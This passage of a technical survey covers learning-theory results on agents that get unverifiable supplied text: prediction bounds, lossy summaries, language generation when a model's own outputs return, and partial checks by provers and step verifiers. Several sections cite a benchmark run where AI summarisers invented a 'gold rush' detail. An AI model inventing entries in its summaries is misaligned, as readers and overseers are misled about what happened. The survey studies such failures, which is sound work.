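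However, the whole 21 bits can fall on one prediction, which means giving the truth a probability of one in two million, and an action based on that prediction may be irreversible. The constant c also depends on the choice of universal computer, and could be much larger than 21 bits if that computer is contrived. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) notes that a suitable choice of computer can make a universal predictor assign almost any probabilities to sequences of one fixed length.

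The bound also covers total loss, but a recipient may care about only some of the bits that follow, such as the test results in a log otherwise full of noise. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) defines the error at a position as the probability given to the wrong bit. If a 100-bit program describes an entire sequence, the errors add up to at most 69 plus a constant. But the paper shows that for bits selected by a computable pattern, the sum can grow without limit. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, though its bound is exponential in the length of the pattern's program. Errors that shrink like 1/n would behave this way, since each soon becomes tiny while their total keeps growing without limit.

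Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, study the closely related problem of the errors a predictor makes after observing x. They first guess that these errors should be limited by roughly the complexity of the true source given x, but the bound needs an extra term. In one version, this term is the complexity of x's length, as above. In a finer version, it is the complexity of x's randomness deficiency, which measures how far x is from typical output of the source.

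### What a supplied program can add

A supplied program may itself be a predictor, perhaps one that an earlier learner produced. No theorem from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover a learner that receives such a program, or a preamble, from an earlier learner and can't verify it. The closest result, by Ebtekar and colleagues, concerns how much information a program can contain that its recipient lacks.

They describe a recipient's background as an "information vantage point", formally a universal computer that can look things up in a fixed store q. The store might hold a snapshot of the web or a model's training data. How much a text conveys depends on this background. For a reader who has memorised Hamlet, the words "Text of Hamlet" convey as much as the full text.

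Let p be the code of a supplied predictor and x the data still to come. The mutual information between p and x is the number of bits by which access to p reduces the universal predictor's loss on x, given that it already has access to q. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that without p, the universal predictor's loss exceeds p's by at most this amount plus a constant. The length of p hardly affects this bound. For example, a million-bit predictor whose code contains 40 bits of information about the data beats the universal predictor by at most 40 bits plus a constant. Even a predictor with an endless supply of random bits, which makes it infinitely long, gains almost nothing from them. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data, even with random numbers.

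If an earlier model wrote a summary from a history that the ideal predictor also holds, the summary gives the predictor no new information, except for whatever the earlier model's weights contained that wasn't in q. An ideal recipient would therefore hardly ever need supplied outputs. Actual recipients need them because they have lost the evidence or don't have enough computing time to work through it. Ebtekar and colleagues leave limits on computing time to future work.

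### What a time limit changes

No algorithm computes K or M. Finding K(x) requires knowing which shorter programs eventually print x, and some of them run forever. The natural fix is to count only programs that finish within t steps, but then some of the theory no longer holds.

Symmetry of information is one property that can fail under time limits, as Goldberg and colleagues note. Without those limits, describing a pair of strings takes about the same number of bits in either order, counting the bits for the first string plus the bits for the second given the first. Multiplication gives an example of the failure, if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe. Describing two random 1,024-bit primes and then their product takes about 2,000 bits, because the product can be computed quickly from the primes. Describing the product first also takes about 2,000 bits, but finding the primes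 from it in reasonable time then requires extra information, such as some of the digits of one prime. A supplied text can thus contain an answer in full and still be of little use to a reader with limited time.

The preamble bound has a similar weakness. Its first step still holds under a time limit, since printing y and carrying on takes little time if some short program prints y quickly. Its second step used the coding theorem, which turns a high probability into a short program, but now that program must also be fast. Goldberg and colleagues report that a time-limited coding theorem holds if NP problems are easy on average, an assumption that, if true, would break most of cryptography. They also report an unconditional version for a probabilistic variant of complexity. Auxiliary input doesn't have this weakness, because a fast program can ignore false reference material as easily as a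 slow one can. Such material still adds only a constant to the program's length.

The survey describes a time-limited predictor that uses both roles at once. A computer runs a random program that can read an auxiliary text z, called advice, and stops it after t steps, which gives a distribution over outputs. The predictor conditions this distribution on an observed prefix y and samples what comes next. A known method can do the sampling, but its running time grows exponentially with the computational depth of y given z. This depth is how much further y can be compressed, given z, with unlimited time than within the time limit. If y is the entire history, the depth can be as large as the program that generated the data.

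The solution is to split the sequence into blocks. When the method predicts a symbol, it treats all earlier blocks as advice and only the current block so far as the prefix. The depths of the blocks add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence, so most blocks are shallow and sampling is fast. However, the predictor starts afresh in each block, which adds around log t bits of loss per block. Longer blocks spread this loss over more symbols. If t is about a million, a block needs about 20,000 symbols, ignoring constants, for the predictor to come within 0.1 of the true probabilities at nine positions in ten. If every symbol were its own block, the predictor would incur the full loss at each symbol, much like the predictor above that had the zeros only as reference material and never learned to expect another zero.

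The method needs an efficient test that separates strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program at all. Such a test would rule out a type of one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. So if the usual beliefs about cryptography hold, an efficient predictor this general doesn't exist. The proof also doesn't cover false advice, because its advice is always the true earlier part of the sequence.

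### Programs that may never stop

A recipient that runs a supplied predictor has the simpler problem that the program may hang. The recipient can limit each run's time and use its own prediction whenever the program exceeds the limit or returns something that isn't a probability. With this fallback, the program always produces a prediction, so it can go into the two-predictor mixture of the previous section, which then loses at most one bit more than the better of the two predictors.

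The recipient doesn't need to know the best cap in advance. It can include eleven copies of the program, with caps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 seconds, and split half the starting weight evenly among them. The program needs to run only once for all eleven copies, because they differ only in when they stop. The mixture then loses at most 4.5 bits more than the copy with the best cap, though the recipient may have to wait 17 minutes for each prediction. A cap limits only running time, so the recipient also needs an isolated machine to prevent an untrusted program from deleting files or sending data.

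Alternatively, the recipient can accept only programs that are certain to stop. In a primitive-recursive program, the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop begins, so the program always finishes, and the recipient can confirm this from its form without running it. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructs a single computable predictor that mixes all forecasters of this kind. It adds them one at a time, giving forecaster e a starting weight of 1/((e+1)(e+2)). On every sequence of bits, its extra mistakes compared with any one of these forecasters shrink toward zero as a fraction of the rounds.

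Leshem also proves that no computable predictor can do this for the larger class of all programs that always stop. For any candidate predictor, one can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the candidate gives the lower probability, allowing for a small error in computing its probabilities. Over 1,000 bits, the candidate's expected number of mistakes is at least 333, while the program that generates the sequence makes none. So a computable recipient can compete with all supplied programs only if those programs are restricted in some way.

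Leshem acknowledges that primitive-recursive programs may still take longer than the age of the universe to run. The same construction works for narrower classes, such as programs with an explicit polynomial time limit, but the guarantee then covers only programs in the chosen class.

### What an honest summary loses

A lossy summary raises a separate question, because the reader no longer has the history and no amount of computing will bring it back. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an exact formula for the cost. An agent acts in rounds. In round t, let H be the history so far, U the summary, which is some fixed function of H, A the action and E the response. The reader sees only U and A. Compared with an ideal predictor that has the whole history, its expected excess log loss is the sum over rounds of two terms:

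I(E; H | U, A) + D(best prediction from U and A ‖ reader's actual prediction).

The first term is conditional mutual information, the number of bits of information about the response that the full history adds to the summary. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected extra log loss from using the reader's probabilities instead of the best ones the summary allows.

Suwandi's example has two rounds. The first response is a fair coin toss, and the second repeats it. A summary that omits the first toss adds one bit to the predictor's loss on the second response, because the predictor can do no better than assign each outcome a probability of one half. More training won't reduce this loss if the summary stays the same.

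A slightly richer case shows the effect of the second term. Suppose the history is three fair tosses, the summary records only which side came up more often, and the next response repeats the first toss. The majority side matches the first toss three times in four. A reader who knows this assigns that side a probability of 0.75 and loses 0.81 bits on average, compared with zero with the full history and one bit with no summary. A reader who mistakes the summary for a record of the first toss and assigns 0.99 loses 1.67 bits on average, which is worse than having no summary. Missing information accounts for 0.81 of those bits and misplaced trust for the other 0.86.

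The second term also covers invented entries, like the gold rush in the *CompAct-Bench* run. If a summariser always adds the same kind of invention, a reader who knows this loses little information. The damage comes from taking the entry at face value. However, using the formula requires knowing how often each history occurs and which summary it produces, and a reader with a single summary knows neither. Suwandi adds that a summary can be sufficient for the histories seen in training and still lack what the agent needs for others.

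### From the ideal predictor to a trained one

Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that frontier models roughly approximate universal induction. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that the preamble bound roughly holds for them, and Li and Teng (2026) show why in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*.

Li and Teng consider a model trained on sequences from many tasks, each with its own frequency. The mixture of all the tasks has the lowest possible average log loss. Suppose training brings the model's average loss, summed over a whole sequence, within 0.01 bits of this minimum. They then pick a prefix that is rare in training, say with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and replace the ideal mixture's next 10,485 predictions after it with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in sequences where the prefix occurs, so the average loss rises by at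 most 0.01 bits. The altered model therefore still meets the training standard, even though on a task that always begins with this prefix, its next 10,485 predictions are random guesses.

Even if a long preamble were regular enough to have probability 2^(−1,000), a model whose average loss is within 0.01 bits of the optimum could guess after it for longer than any task could last. The 21-bit preamble bound depends on getting the probabilities right after every prefix, including prefixes that never occur in training, where errors barely affect average loss.

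This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that training tends to produce it. Li and Teng prove that the extra squared error, averaged over tasks in their training proportions, is at most of the order of the shortfall in loss, here 0.01. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most of the order of log C plus C times the shortfall. This is a reason to train on rare but important inputs, which for agents would include wrong summaries and odd preambles. Doing so doesn't help with kinds of text that nobody thought to include.

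Suwandi works out what the same shortfall allows after a particular history. If the history occurs with probability p, the 0.01 bits permit a shortfall of up to 0.01/p once it has occurred. Over all histories together, the model's probability for any event is within 0.06 of the ideal one. After a history that occurs once in a hundred tasks, the bound is only 0.59, and after one that occurs once in a thousand, it guarantees nothing. The state in which an agent resumes from a mistaken summary could easily be that rare.

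Situations can also be rare in training because an agent chooses which ones it meets. If a supplied plan recommends an action that the training runs never included, the loss on those runs doesn't constrain the model's predictions about what follows. In one of Suwandi's examples, every training run contains only the safe action, and the model matches the ideal predictor perfectly on those runs. But the model is wrong about the untried action, so a planner that relies on it chooses a worse action. Low loss on text the agent didn't act on can't rule out this failure, and Suwandi stresses that the bounds don't certify any trained network, because nobody has shown that one meets their assumptions.

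## Learning in the limit with supplied information and returned outputs

The results so far limit a recipient's total loss. An older branch of learning theory requires only that a learner eventually stop making mistakes, however long that takes. This standard is crude, but it allows exact answers to two questions about text that a learner can't check: how much a hint helps if it may be false, and what happens when a learner's own outputs come back to it looking like evidence.

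### Identifying a language and generating from it

In this theory, a language is a set of strings, and whole numbers can serve as the strings. For example, the three languages No-1, No-3 and No-5 each contain every positive even number and two of the numbers 1, 3 and 5. Each is named for the number it leaves out. An adversary secretly picks one of the three languages as the target, then lists the target's members one at a time. It can list them in any order and repeat them, but every member must eventually appear.

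In E. Mark Gold's 1967 model, identification in the limit, the learner names a language after each example and succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target. Here the learner only has to wait for two odd numbers. Once 1 and 5 have appeared, for instance, the target must be No-3.

Gold showed that learners can identify every finite family of languages in this sense, but not every infinite one. For example, learners cannot identify the family that contains the language of all integers and, for each n, the language of all integers from −n upwards. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the target. The adversary then shows −1 and continues the list until the learner names "−1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. The full list contains every integer, but the learner changes its answer infinitely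 often.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed an easier task in 2024, generation in the limit. After each example, the learner outputs one string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target language and hasn't yet appeared among the examples. With the three languages, a new even number always works. With the infinite family, any integer above the largest example so far works. The learner never has to identify the target language. They proved that generation is possible for every countable family of infinite languages, which is a family whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

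### A true bound on program size

Gold's model also covers functions. The learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and has to settle on a program that computes f. Gold showed that no computable learner can do this for every computable function. Rūsiņš Freivalds and Rolf Wiehagen proved in 1979 that a computable learner can if it is also given an upper bound on the size of the shortest program for f.

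The proof works by elimination. Suppose the bound is 20 bits. There are about two million programs of at most that length, and at least one of them computes f. The learner runs them all in parallel on every input, for longer and longer, and strikes out any that returns a wrong value. Some wrong programs are never struck out, because they run forever on the inputs they can't handle. These can stay on the list, because the learner's answer is a merged program that runs all the survivors on the given input and returns the first value that any of them produces. Once every program that ever returns a wrong value is gone, each survivor returns either the right value or nothing, and the program that computes f always returns, so the merged program computes f. The list can shrink only about two million times, so the learner's answer eventually stops changing, although the learner can't tell when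 it has.

The argument still holds if the supplied bound is larger than necessary. If the bound is 30 bits when 20 would do, the learner has about a thousand times as many programs to run.

Sanjay Jain and Arun Sharma extended this result in the early 1990s to grammars for languages and to final programs that may be wrong on some inputs. They also studied partial explanations, programs that account for only part of the function. They measured the quality of such a program by the density of the inputs it covers, and found that better programs let learners succeed on more functions. Mark Fulk and Jain examined inaccuracies in the examples themselves. For functions, they found missing data strictly worse than false data. If the data include a false value for f(3), the true value eventually appears too, and the conflict reveals an error, but a learner cannot tell a missing value from one that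 has not arrived yet.

### What a false bound does

Suppose the bound is too low, so that no permitted program computes f. For example, let f double its input, and let the bound allow three programs. The first returns 0 for every input, the second squares its input, and the third never stops. The value f(1) = 2 rules out the first two programs, which return 0 and 1. No value can rule out the third, because it never returns anything, so the learner settles on a merged program that never returns anything either.

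If the examples had refuted all three programs, the learner could have inferred that the bound was false. But no observation ever contradicts its answer. The learner can't treat a missing output as a refutation, because a correct program might also take longer than the learner has waited so far.

No computable learner can always use the bound when it is true and fall back on its own methods when it is false, even for very easy functions. Take the functions that return 0 on all but finitely many inputs. A learner can identify these without any bound by always guessing that the values it hasn't seen are zeros. Suppose some learner identifies them whatever bound it receives, and also identifies every function whose bound is true. We can write a program that computes its own length n, a standard trick, and runs this learner with the bound n. The program defines a function f piece by piece. After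 each piece, it searches for a continuation that makes the learner change its answer, trying both a run of zeros and a 1 followed by a run of zeros. One of them must work, because if the zeros went on forever, the two continuations would give two different easy functions, and the learner must give different answers for them. The program adds that continuation to f and repeats. It computes f and has length n, so the bound is true, but the learner keeps changing its answer and never identifies f.

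In the first section's terms, a learner that gets the full benefit of every true bound can't also be robust to false ones. The two-predictor mixture achieved both, up to a small extra loss, because it only had to predict the next value. Here, the learner must commit to a single explanation for all future inputs, and even a correct answer after every round doesn't remove the conflict.

### Outputs that return unmarked

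*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a generator whose earlier outputs can reappear among its examples. In each round, the adversary shows either a member of the target or any string that the generator has already output, without saying which. The gold rush in the *CompAct-Bench* run reappeared similarly.

The effect depends on how strong a guarantee the generator must give. In uniform generation, every output must be correct once d distinct examples have appeared, and the same d must work for the whole family of languages. In non-uniform generation, d may depend on the target language. In generation in the limit, the time of the last mistake may also depend on the order of the examples, and the adversary must eventually show every member of the target. Proper generation in the limit is stricter, because the generator must output a whole language from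 the family, and from some point on every language it outputs must lie entirely inside the target. In this setting, the adversary may return any string from any language the generator has output. Racca and colleagues compare this to a developer who releases successive models that other people use to produce text.

| Guarantee | Finite families | Countable families | All families |
|---|---|---|---|
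| Uniform | survives replay | survives replay | survives replay |
| Non-uniform | survives replay | fails for some | fails for some |
| In the limit | survives replay | survives replay | fails for some |
| Proper, in the limit | fails for some | fails for some | fails for some |

Uniform generation is still possible with replay because the generator knows in advance how many distinct examples it needs, d. The first example must be genuine, since there is nothing to replay yet. The generator outputs that example repeatedly until it has seen d distinct ones. Until then, the adversary can replay only that first example, which is in the target, so all d examples are genuine. After that, the generator's outputs are correct, so replaying them does no harm.

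Non-uniform generation has no fixed d to wait for. One example is a collection containing the language of all positive integers and, for each n, the language "up to n", which contains 1 to n, zero and all negative integers. Without replay, the generator can output new positive integers until it sees a number that isn't positive, then switch to new negative ones. If the target is "up to 3", its outputs are correct after at most four distinct examples.

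With replay, no generator can give this kind of guarantee for the family. Suppose a generator is guaranteed to be correct on the positive integers after three distinct examples. The adversary shows 1, 2 and 3, then returns each output as the next example. Since the target could be the positive integers, every output must be a new positive integer. But the target could also be "up to 3", with every example after the third a replay. The number of distinct examples keeps growing, so it eventually passes the generator's threshold for that target too. From then on, each output must be a new member of both languages, but they share only 1, 2 and 3, which have all appeared. The same argument works for any other threshold.

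Generation in the limit avoids this problem because the adversary must eventually show every member. If the target is "up to 3", then 0 must appear, and it is reliable evidence as long as the generator has never output it. Racca and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called Witness Protection, which treats an example as certain only if the algorithm had not already output that string. It picks strings that distinguish between the languages that still fit the certain examples, and it does not output them. When one of these protected strings appears, it must be genuine, and it rules out every language that lacks it. The algorithm needs only a way to test whether a given string belongs to a given language, and it works for every countable family.

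For larger families, a single replay can prevent generation in the limit. Racca and colleagues construct a family in which a row of marker strings indicates which integer distinguishes the possible targets. The adversary shows only markers until the generator outputs a new one, then returns that marker as input. The generator can't tell whether this last marker is genuine, so it can't determine which integer to check for.

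### Three languages and one stream

Proper generation can fail even for finite families. Racca and colleagues proved this with four languages. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof with three languages (No-1, No-3 and No-5) taken from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose some deterministic learner succeeds on this family under replay. The adversary first shows 2, which belongs to all three languages. The learner must name one, say No-1, which contains 3, 5 and the even numbers. The adversary then lists all the even numbers together with 1, 3 and 5.

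This stream is legal if the target is No-3. Every member of No-3 appears, and the adversary may return the only other example, 3, because it belongs to No-1, which the learner has named. The stream is also legal if the target is No-5, because every member of No-5 appears and the only other example, 5, belongs to No-1.

The learner sees the same stream in both cases, so it gives the same answers. If it succeeds in both, then from some point on, every language it names is contained in both No-3 and No-5. These two languages share only the even numbers and 1, but every language in the family contains two odd numbers, so none fits. If the learner names No-3 or No-5 first, the same argument applies with the numbers exchanged. Therefore, no such learner exists, whatever its memory or computing power.

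Li and Zhang report that they verified this proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to judge whether the formal definitions match the intended model of replay. Formalising another published proof led Li and Zhang to find an intermediate claim that was false in some cases, and they repaired the argument without changing the theorem.

This can happen with three languages, but not with fewer. With two languages, if one contains the other, the learner can always name the smaller. If neither contains the other, the learner can name either one. Any string outside the named language must then be genuine, so the target must be the other language. With three languages, the problem arises because the learner has to name one of them. A generator that outputs single strings can avoid it by keeping to even numbers, which are safe for every target.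 Adding the language of even numbers to the family would also solve the problem, because the learner could name that language without ever claiming anything about 1, 3 or 5.

Li and Zhang also prove an exact condition for proper generation from any finite family. After its first answer, the learner may be unable to distinguish targets that agree on everything outside that answer. After No-1, for example, it may confuse No-3 and No-5, because each adds only the number 1. The condition is that, for every first example, the learner has a first answer such that each group of indistinguishable targets has a common subset that is also in the family. The learner then updates only on strings outside its first answer, because any string inside it might be a replay. With N languages in the family, it changes its answer at most N times.

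### Carrying forward only the last output

These learners remember everything they have seen, whereas a compacted agent has lost most of its history. Kleinberg and colleagues study learners that keep only their last answer and have no replay. Such a learner fails again on the three languages if its answers must be No-1, No-3 or No-5.

Under one promising but unsuccessful rule, the learner keeps its answer as long as the current example fits. When an odd number contradicts the answer, the learner switches to No-5 on seeing 1, to No-1 on seeing 3, and to No-3 on seeing 5. This would work if the learner could begin with a blank answer and apply the same switches to the first odd number. For example, if it saw 1 and later 5, it would switch to No-5 and then to No-3, which is correct.

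But the learner has to begin with one of the three names. Suppose it begins with No-5 and the target is No-1. If it sees a 3, it keeps No-5, because 3 is consistent with that answer. If it then sees a 5, it switches to No-3. Unless 3 appears again, the learner keeps this wrong answer forever. When it reads its last answer, it can't tell whether it chose that answer based on evidence or started with it arbitrarily. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every other rule fails too.

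They also prove that, for every finite family, a learner that remembers only its last answer can meet the slightly lower standard of settling on a language that differs from the target in only finitely many strings. In the three-language family, every answer meets that standard.

A learner that outputs strings can get around the limit on memory by storing its history in its output. Suppose the examples so far are 1, 5 and 2. The learner can output 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5² = 12,150. This number is even, so it belongs to all three languages, and it is larger than every example, so it is new. In the next round, the learner factors 12,150, recovers its whole history from the exponents, and adds the latest example as the exponent of 7. Kleinberg and colleagues give a general version of this coding for every finite family. They don't regard it as a success, because it only hides an unlimited memory inside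 the output.

The code is also fragile. If 1,350 came back in place of 12,150, the learner would decode it as 1, 3 and 2 and could not tell that the second example had been 5. An output can therefore be a valid member of the language and still be a false record of the earlier examples.

Which examples a learner keeps can matter more than how many. Kleinberg and colleagues study generators that output infinite sets, and measure the share of the target language that these sets can be guaranteed to cover at infinitely many points in the stream, given the worst family of languages of a given size. For a family of seven languages, a generator with no memory can guarantee one twentieth. Keeping the last thousand examples doesn't improve this figure, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative examples between the informative ones. If the generator chooses which examples to keep, two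 are enough to guarantee at least one sixth, and five are enough to guarantee the full target. For agents, this suggests keeping a few decisive pieces of raw evidence alongside the summary, and not just the most recent steps.

### When a single false string matters

Replay returns only strings that the generator has output, so the generator can avoid trouble by withholding some strings. It can't control errors from other sources this way. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) show in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a single false example from such a source can make generation impossible.

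Their family has two kinds of language. An "up" language contains 0 and every integer from some point on. A "down" language lacks 0 and contains every negative integer. Either kind may also contain any other integers. When all examples are genuine, the generator can output smaller and smaller negative integers until it sees 0, then larger and larger positive integers. From some point on, all its outputs belong to the language.

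Suppose the adversary may insert one false string. It shows 0, then 1, 2, 3 and so on. The target could be an up language, so at some point the generator must output a new, larger number. The adversary never shows that number. It shows −1 instead, then continues with still larger numbers until the generator outputs another new one. It repeats this with −2, −3 and so on, leaving out each new number the generator outputs. The finished stream contains every negative integer and is a complete list of a down language plus one false string, 0. The generator has output infinitely many numbers outside that language. The adversary can force the same failure by leaving 0 out of an up language. Replay can't force it, because the generator can avoid ever outputting 0, as Racca and colleagues observe about a closely related family.

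Knowing a limit on the number of false strings can also help the generator. In another family that Bai and colleagues construct, some languages contain all the negative integers and the rest contain none. If at most three strings are false, the generator can wait until −1, −2, −3 and −4 have all appeared before concluding that the language contains the negative integers, since at least one of the four must be genuine. The same method works for any known limit. As with program size, it still works if the limit is set too high, but it can fail if the limit is too low. If the generator knows only that the number of false strings is finite, no method works for this family.

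These families are uncountable because they allow every possible set of extra integers. Ananth Raman and Vinod Raman found in 2025 that a finite number of false examples has little effect on generation from countable families. Programs can define only countably many languages, so we can probably infer little from the impossibility results of Bai and colleagues about how often a false sentence would ruin a real model's work.

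### From infinite streams to real models

Racca and colleagues were concerned with training, since web text increasingly contains the outputs of earlier models. But their generator is a function from the examples so far to an output, so the theorems also apply to text in a model's input. They hold for any architecture and therefore don't use any properties specific to language models.

The standard of success is far from what a user would want. A generator can be wrong for its first billion outputs and still succeed in the limit, which doesn't help an agent that makes ten decisions from a summary. Failure by this standard can also have little to do with how often a learner is wrong in practice. A learner that names No-3 when the target is No-5 fails, but its answer contains only one false string, the number 5. If we picked members of No-3 below a million at random, about one in 500,000 would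 be wrong. That may not matter, or it may matter a great deal if the false string is an instruction to delete a database.

Real streams, such as a web crawl or a summariser's output, are also less hostile than an adversary that knows the generator's rule and chooses each example to defeat it. Racca and colleagues suggest that proper generation might become possible if the replayed strings were random members of the named language.

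The positive results are too favourable in another respect. Witness Protection needs an exact record of everything the generator has output, and it discards only exact copies. Racca and colleagues acknowledge that returned text may be paraphrased, edited, mixed with human writing or produced by a different model. An agent that continues from a summary may no longer have that record, and might not recognise a reworded version of its own guess.

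The ambiguity behind the three-language proof can arise without an infinite stream. If a summary states that a town had a gold rush, that detail may have come from the original puzzle, or the agent may have made it up. A reader that has only the summary sees the same words in both cases, so greater ability won't help it tell them apart. A label showing who introduced each item would distinguish the two cases, and Racca and colleagues also see their results as a reason to track where text comes from. The software that runs the agent would have to attach these labels, because a label written by the summariser would be another claim that the reader can't check.

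## Partial checks that can stand in for verification

A recipient that can't verify a supplied output may still be able to test part of it, for example with a little fresh data, a second source that contradicts the first, or some solved problems to try the output on. A partial check takes much less work than redoing the task, and sometimes it comes with a guarantee. That guarantee depends on assumptions about the data, the sources or the checker, which don't hold for some supplied outputs.

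### Testing a guess costs less than learning

Suppose a source produces lists of d = 10,000 independent yes-or-no answers, and p is the list of true probabilities of a "yes" at each position. The recipient has an earlier model's guess at p, called q, and can draw fresh lists from the source. It must estimate p to within a distance of ε = 0.1, where distance is the square root of the summed squared errors.

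If the recipient ignores the guess, it can average n lists. When the probabilities are near one half, the average at each position is off by about 0.5/√n. The squared errors add up over all positions to about d/(4n), so n has to be on the order of d/ε², or a million lists if we ignore constants. With only 10,000 lists, each position would be off by about 0.005 and the whole estimate by a distance of 0.5, which is five times the allowed error.

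Testing the guess is easier than learning p because the recipient needs only one number, the distance between p and q. Bhattacharyya, John and colleagues (2025), in *Product distribution learning with imperfect advice*, draw about m lists, compare the number of "yes" answers X at each position with the number mq that the guess predicts, and add up (X − mq)² − X over all positions. Subtracting X removes what chance alone would contribute on average, so the total is near zero for a correct guess and near m²ε² for a guess at distance ε. Chance still pushes each term up or down, but these errors mostly cancel, leaving noise of only about m√d in the total. A guess at distance ε therefore becomes detectable once m is on the order of √d/ε², or 10,000 lists, which is a hundredth of what learning requires.

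A guess that fails this test may still be nearly right. Five of its 10,000 entries might be off by 0.1 each, for example, which puts it at a distance of 0.22. The theorem of Bhattacharyya and colleagues covers such cases. It assumes that the positions are independent and that every true probability lies between τ and 1 − τ for some known τ. Let ‖p − q‖₁ be the sum of the guess's absolute errors, and let η be a setting between 0 and 1/4 that the recipient chooses. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm then needs

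(d/ε²) · [ d^(−η) + min{1, ‖p − q‖₁² / (d^(1−4η) τ⁶ ε²)} ]

samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ the recipient picks, it returns a distribution within total variation distance ε of the truth, which means that the two never differ by more than ε on the probability of any event. The recipient doesn't need to know in advance how good the guess is.

The algorithm splits the positions into blocks and tests each block, raising the tolerance until the block passes. This gives an upper limit λ on the guess's total error. If λ is below ε√d, which is 10 in the example, the algorithm looks for the list that best fits the data among those whose total difference from the guess is at most λ. Otherwise it discards the guess, draws a number of samples on the order of d/ε², and averages them. A bad guess therefore wastes little more than the samples used for testing.

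The savings are smaller than the comparison between testing and learning suggests. If we ignore constants, logarithms and τ, a perfect guess with η = 1/4 reduces the requirement from a million samples to 100,000. The guess with five bad entries needs about 500,000 samples at η = 0.1, but at η = 1/4 the formula gives 1.1 million, so the guess saves no samples. When τ = 1/4, the factor 1/τ⁶ is 4,096, and the theorem guarantees a benefit from an imperfect guess only when d is far larger than 10,000.

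Some of these limits apply to every algorithm. Once the guess's total error reaches ε√d, learning takes on the order of d/ε² samples. The condition on τ is also unavoidable. Suppose the probability of a "yes" is 1 in 100,000 at some positions and 2 in 100,000 at others, and the guess is 1 in 100,000 everywhere. Its total error is at most 0.1, but finding where it is wrong takes on the order of d/ε samples, or 100,000, because most lists contain no "yes". Bhattacharyya and colleagues found the need for this condition somewhat surprising, since testing works without any such condition.

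### Two sources, one of them honest

Fresh data can be very expensive. Checking a single prediction about how proteins interact, for example, may require making the proteins and imaging them. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a learner that must pick the more accurate of two models with help from two provers, which are powerful programs that can look up the truth and run the models. One prover follows the rules and the other may do anything, and the learner doesn't know which is which.

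In their simplest protocol, the learner draws some inputs and asks both provers for the true answers and for the two models' predictions. If the provers disagree about any value, the learner picks one such value and looks it up itself. It then accepts all the other values from the prover that was right about that one. A learner on its own would need on the order of 10,000 true answers to compare the models' error rates to within one percentage point, but with the provers it needs one.

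If the models differ on only one input in a billion, a random sample will almost never include an input where they disagree. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a protocol that lets the learner draw random inputs only from the set where the models disagree, and that prevents a dishonest prover from skewing the draw. When answers are either right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely, the learner picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, except with a small fixed probability. It still looks up only one true answer. For more general measures of error and other input distributions, the factor is 3 + ε. A learner with a single prover would have to look up the true answer for almost every input to do as well.

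In general, the provers' work grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid this growth, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

The guarantee also fails if both provers make the same errors. Suppose two models give different yes-or-no answers on 100 sampled inputs, and the first model is right on 60 of them. If both provers report the wrong answer as correct on the same 30 of those 60, the first model appears to be right 30 times and the second 70 times. Because the provers never disagree, the simple protocol never looks anything up, and the learner picks the worse model.

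Two language models that summarise the same history do not fit the assumption well, because neither has an incentive to contradict the other. All twelve summarisers in the *CompAct-Bench* run included the gold rush in their summaries, so comparing any two would not have exposed it. Provers with opposite goals are more promising. Canetti and colleagues think their protocols often keep their guarantees when both provers are self-interested but want opposite results, though their definition requires an honest prover. Without such provers, the recipient has to use some of its lookups to check values on which the provers agree. If 5% of those values are wrong, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error.

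### Checking reasoning one step at a time

A chain of reasoning contains more to check than a bare answer does. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse verifiers that take a problem and a chain of reasoning and judge each step in turn. They assume local checkability: the problem and the earlier steps contain enough information to determine whether the next step is correct. Formally, the learner starts with a class of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with an expert.

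During training, the verifier predicts the first faulty step in each chain, and the expert then reveals the right answer. Accepting a faulty step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake. Soundness mistakes are usually worse because later steps may build on the error, whereas the system can try again after rejecting a correct step.

Avoiding soundness mistakes altogether can mean rejecting many correct chains. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 possible chains is faulty and each candidate verifier rejects a different one. A verifier that must never accept a faulty chain has to reject every new chain, and it may wrongly reject 1,023 of them. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every chain until the expert objects to one, and then reject only that chain.

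Balcan and colleagues work out the best possible trade-off for any class of verifiers. For a class of 1,024 verifiers, their bounds allow at most 1,023 mistakes in total if none may be a soundness mistake, 44 if one may be, and 18 if two may be. If both types of mistake count equally, a majority vote among the verifiers that have made no mistakes so far is wrong at most 10 times. These limits hold for any sequence of chains, including those a generator writes in response to the verifier's earlier verdicts.

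A good verifier can make a weak generator much more reliable. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of producing a correct next step whenever the previous steps are correct. It then completes a ten-step chain correctly about once in a thousand attempts. If a perfect verifier screens each step and the model gets up to ten tries per step, it succeeds more than 99% of the time, because it no longer has to get every step right in the same attempt.

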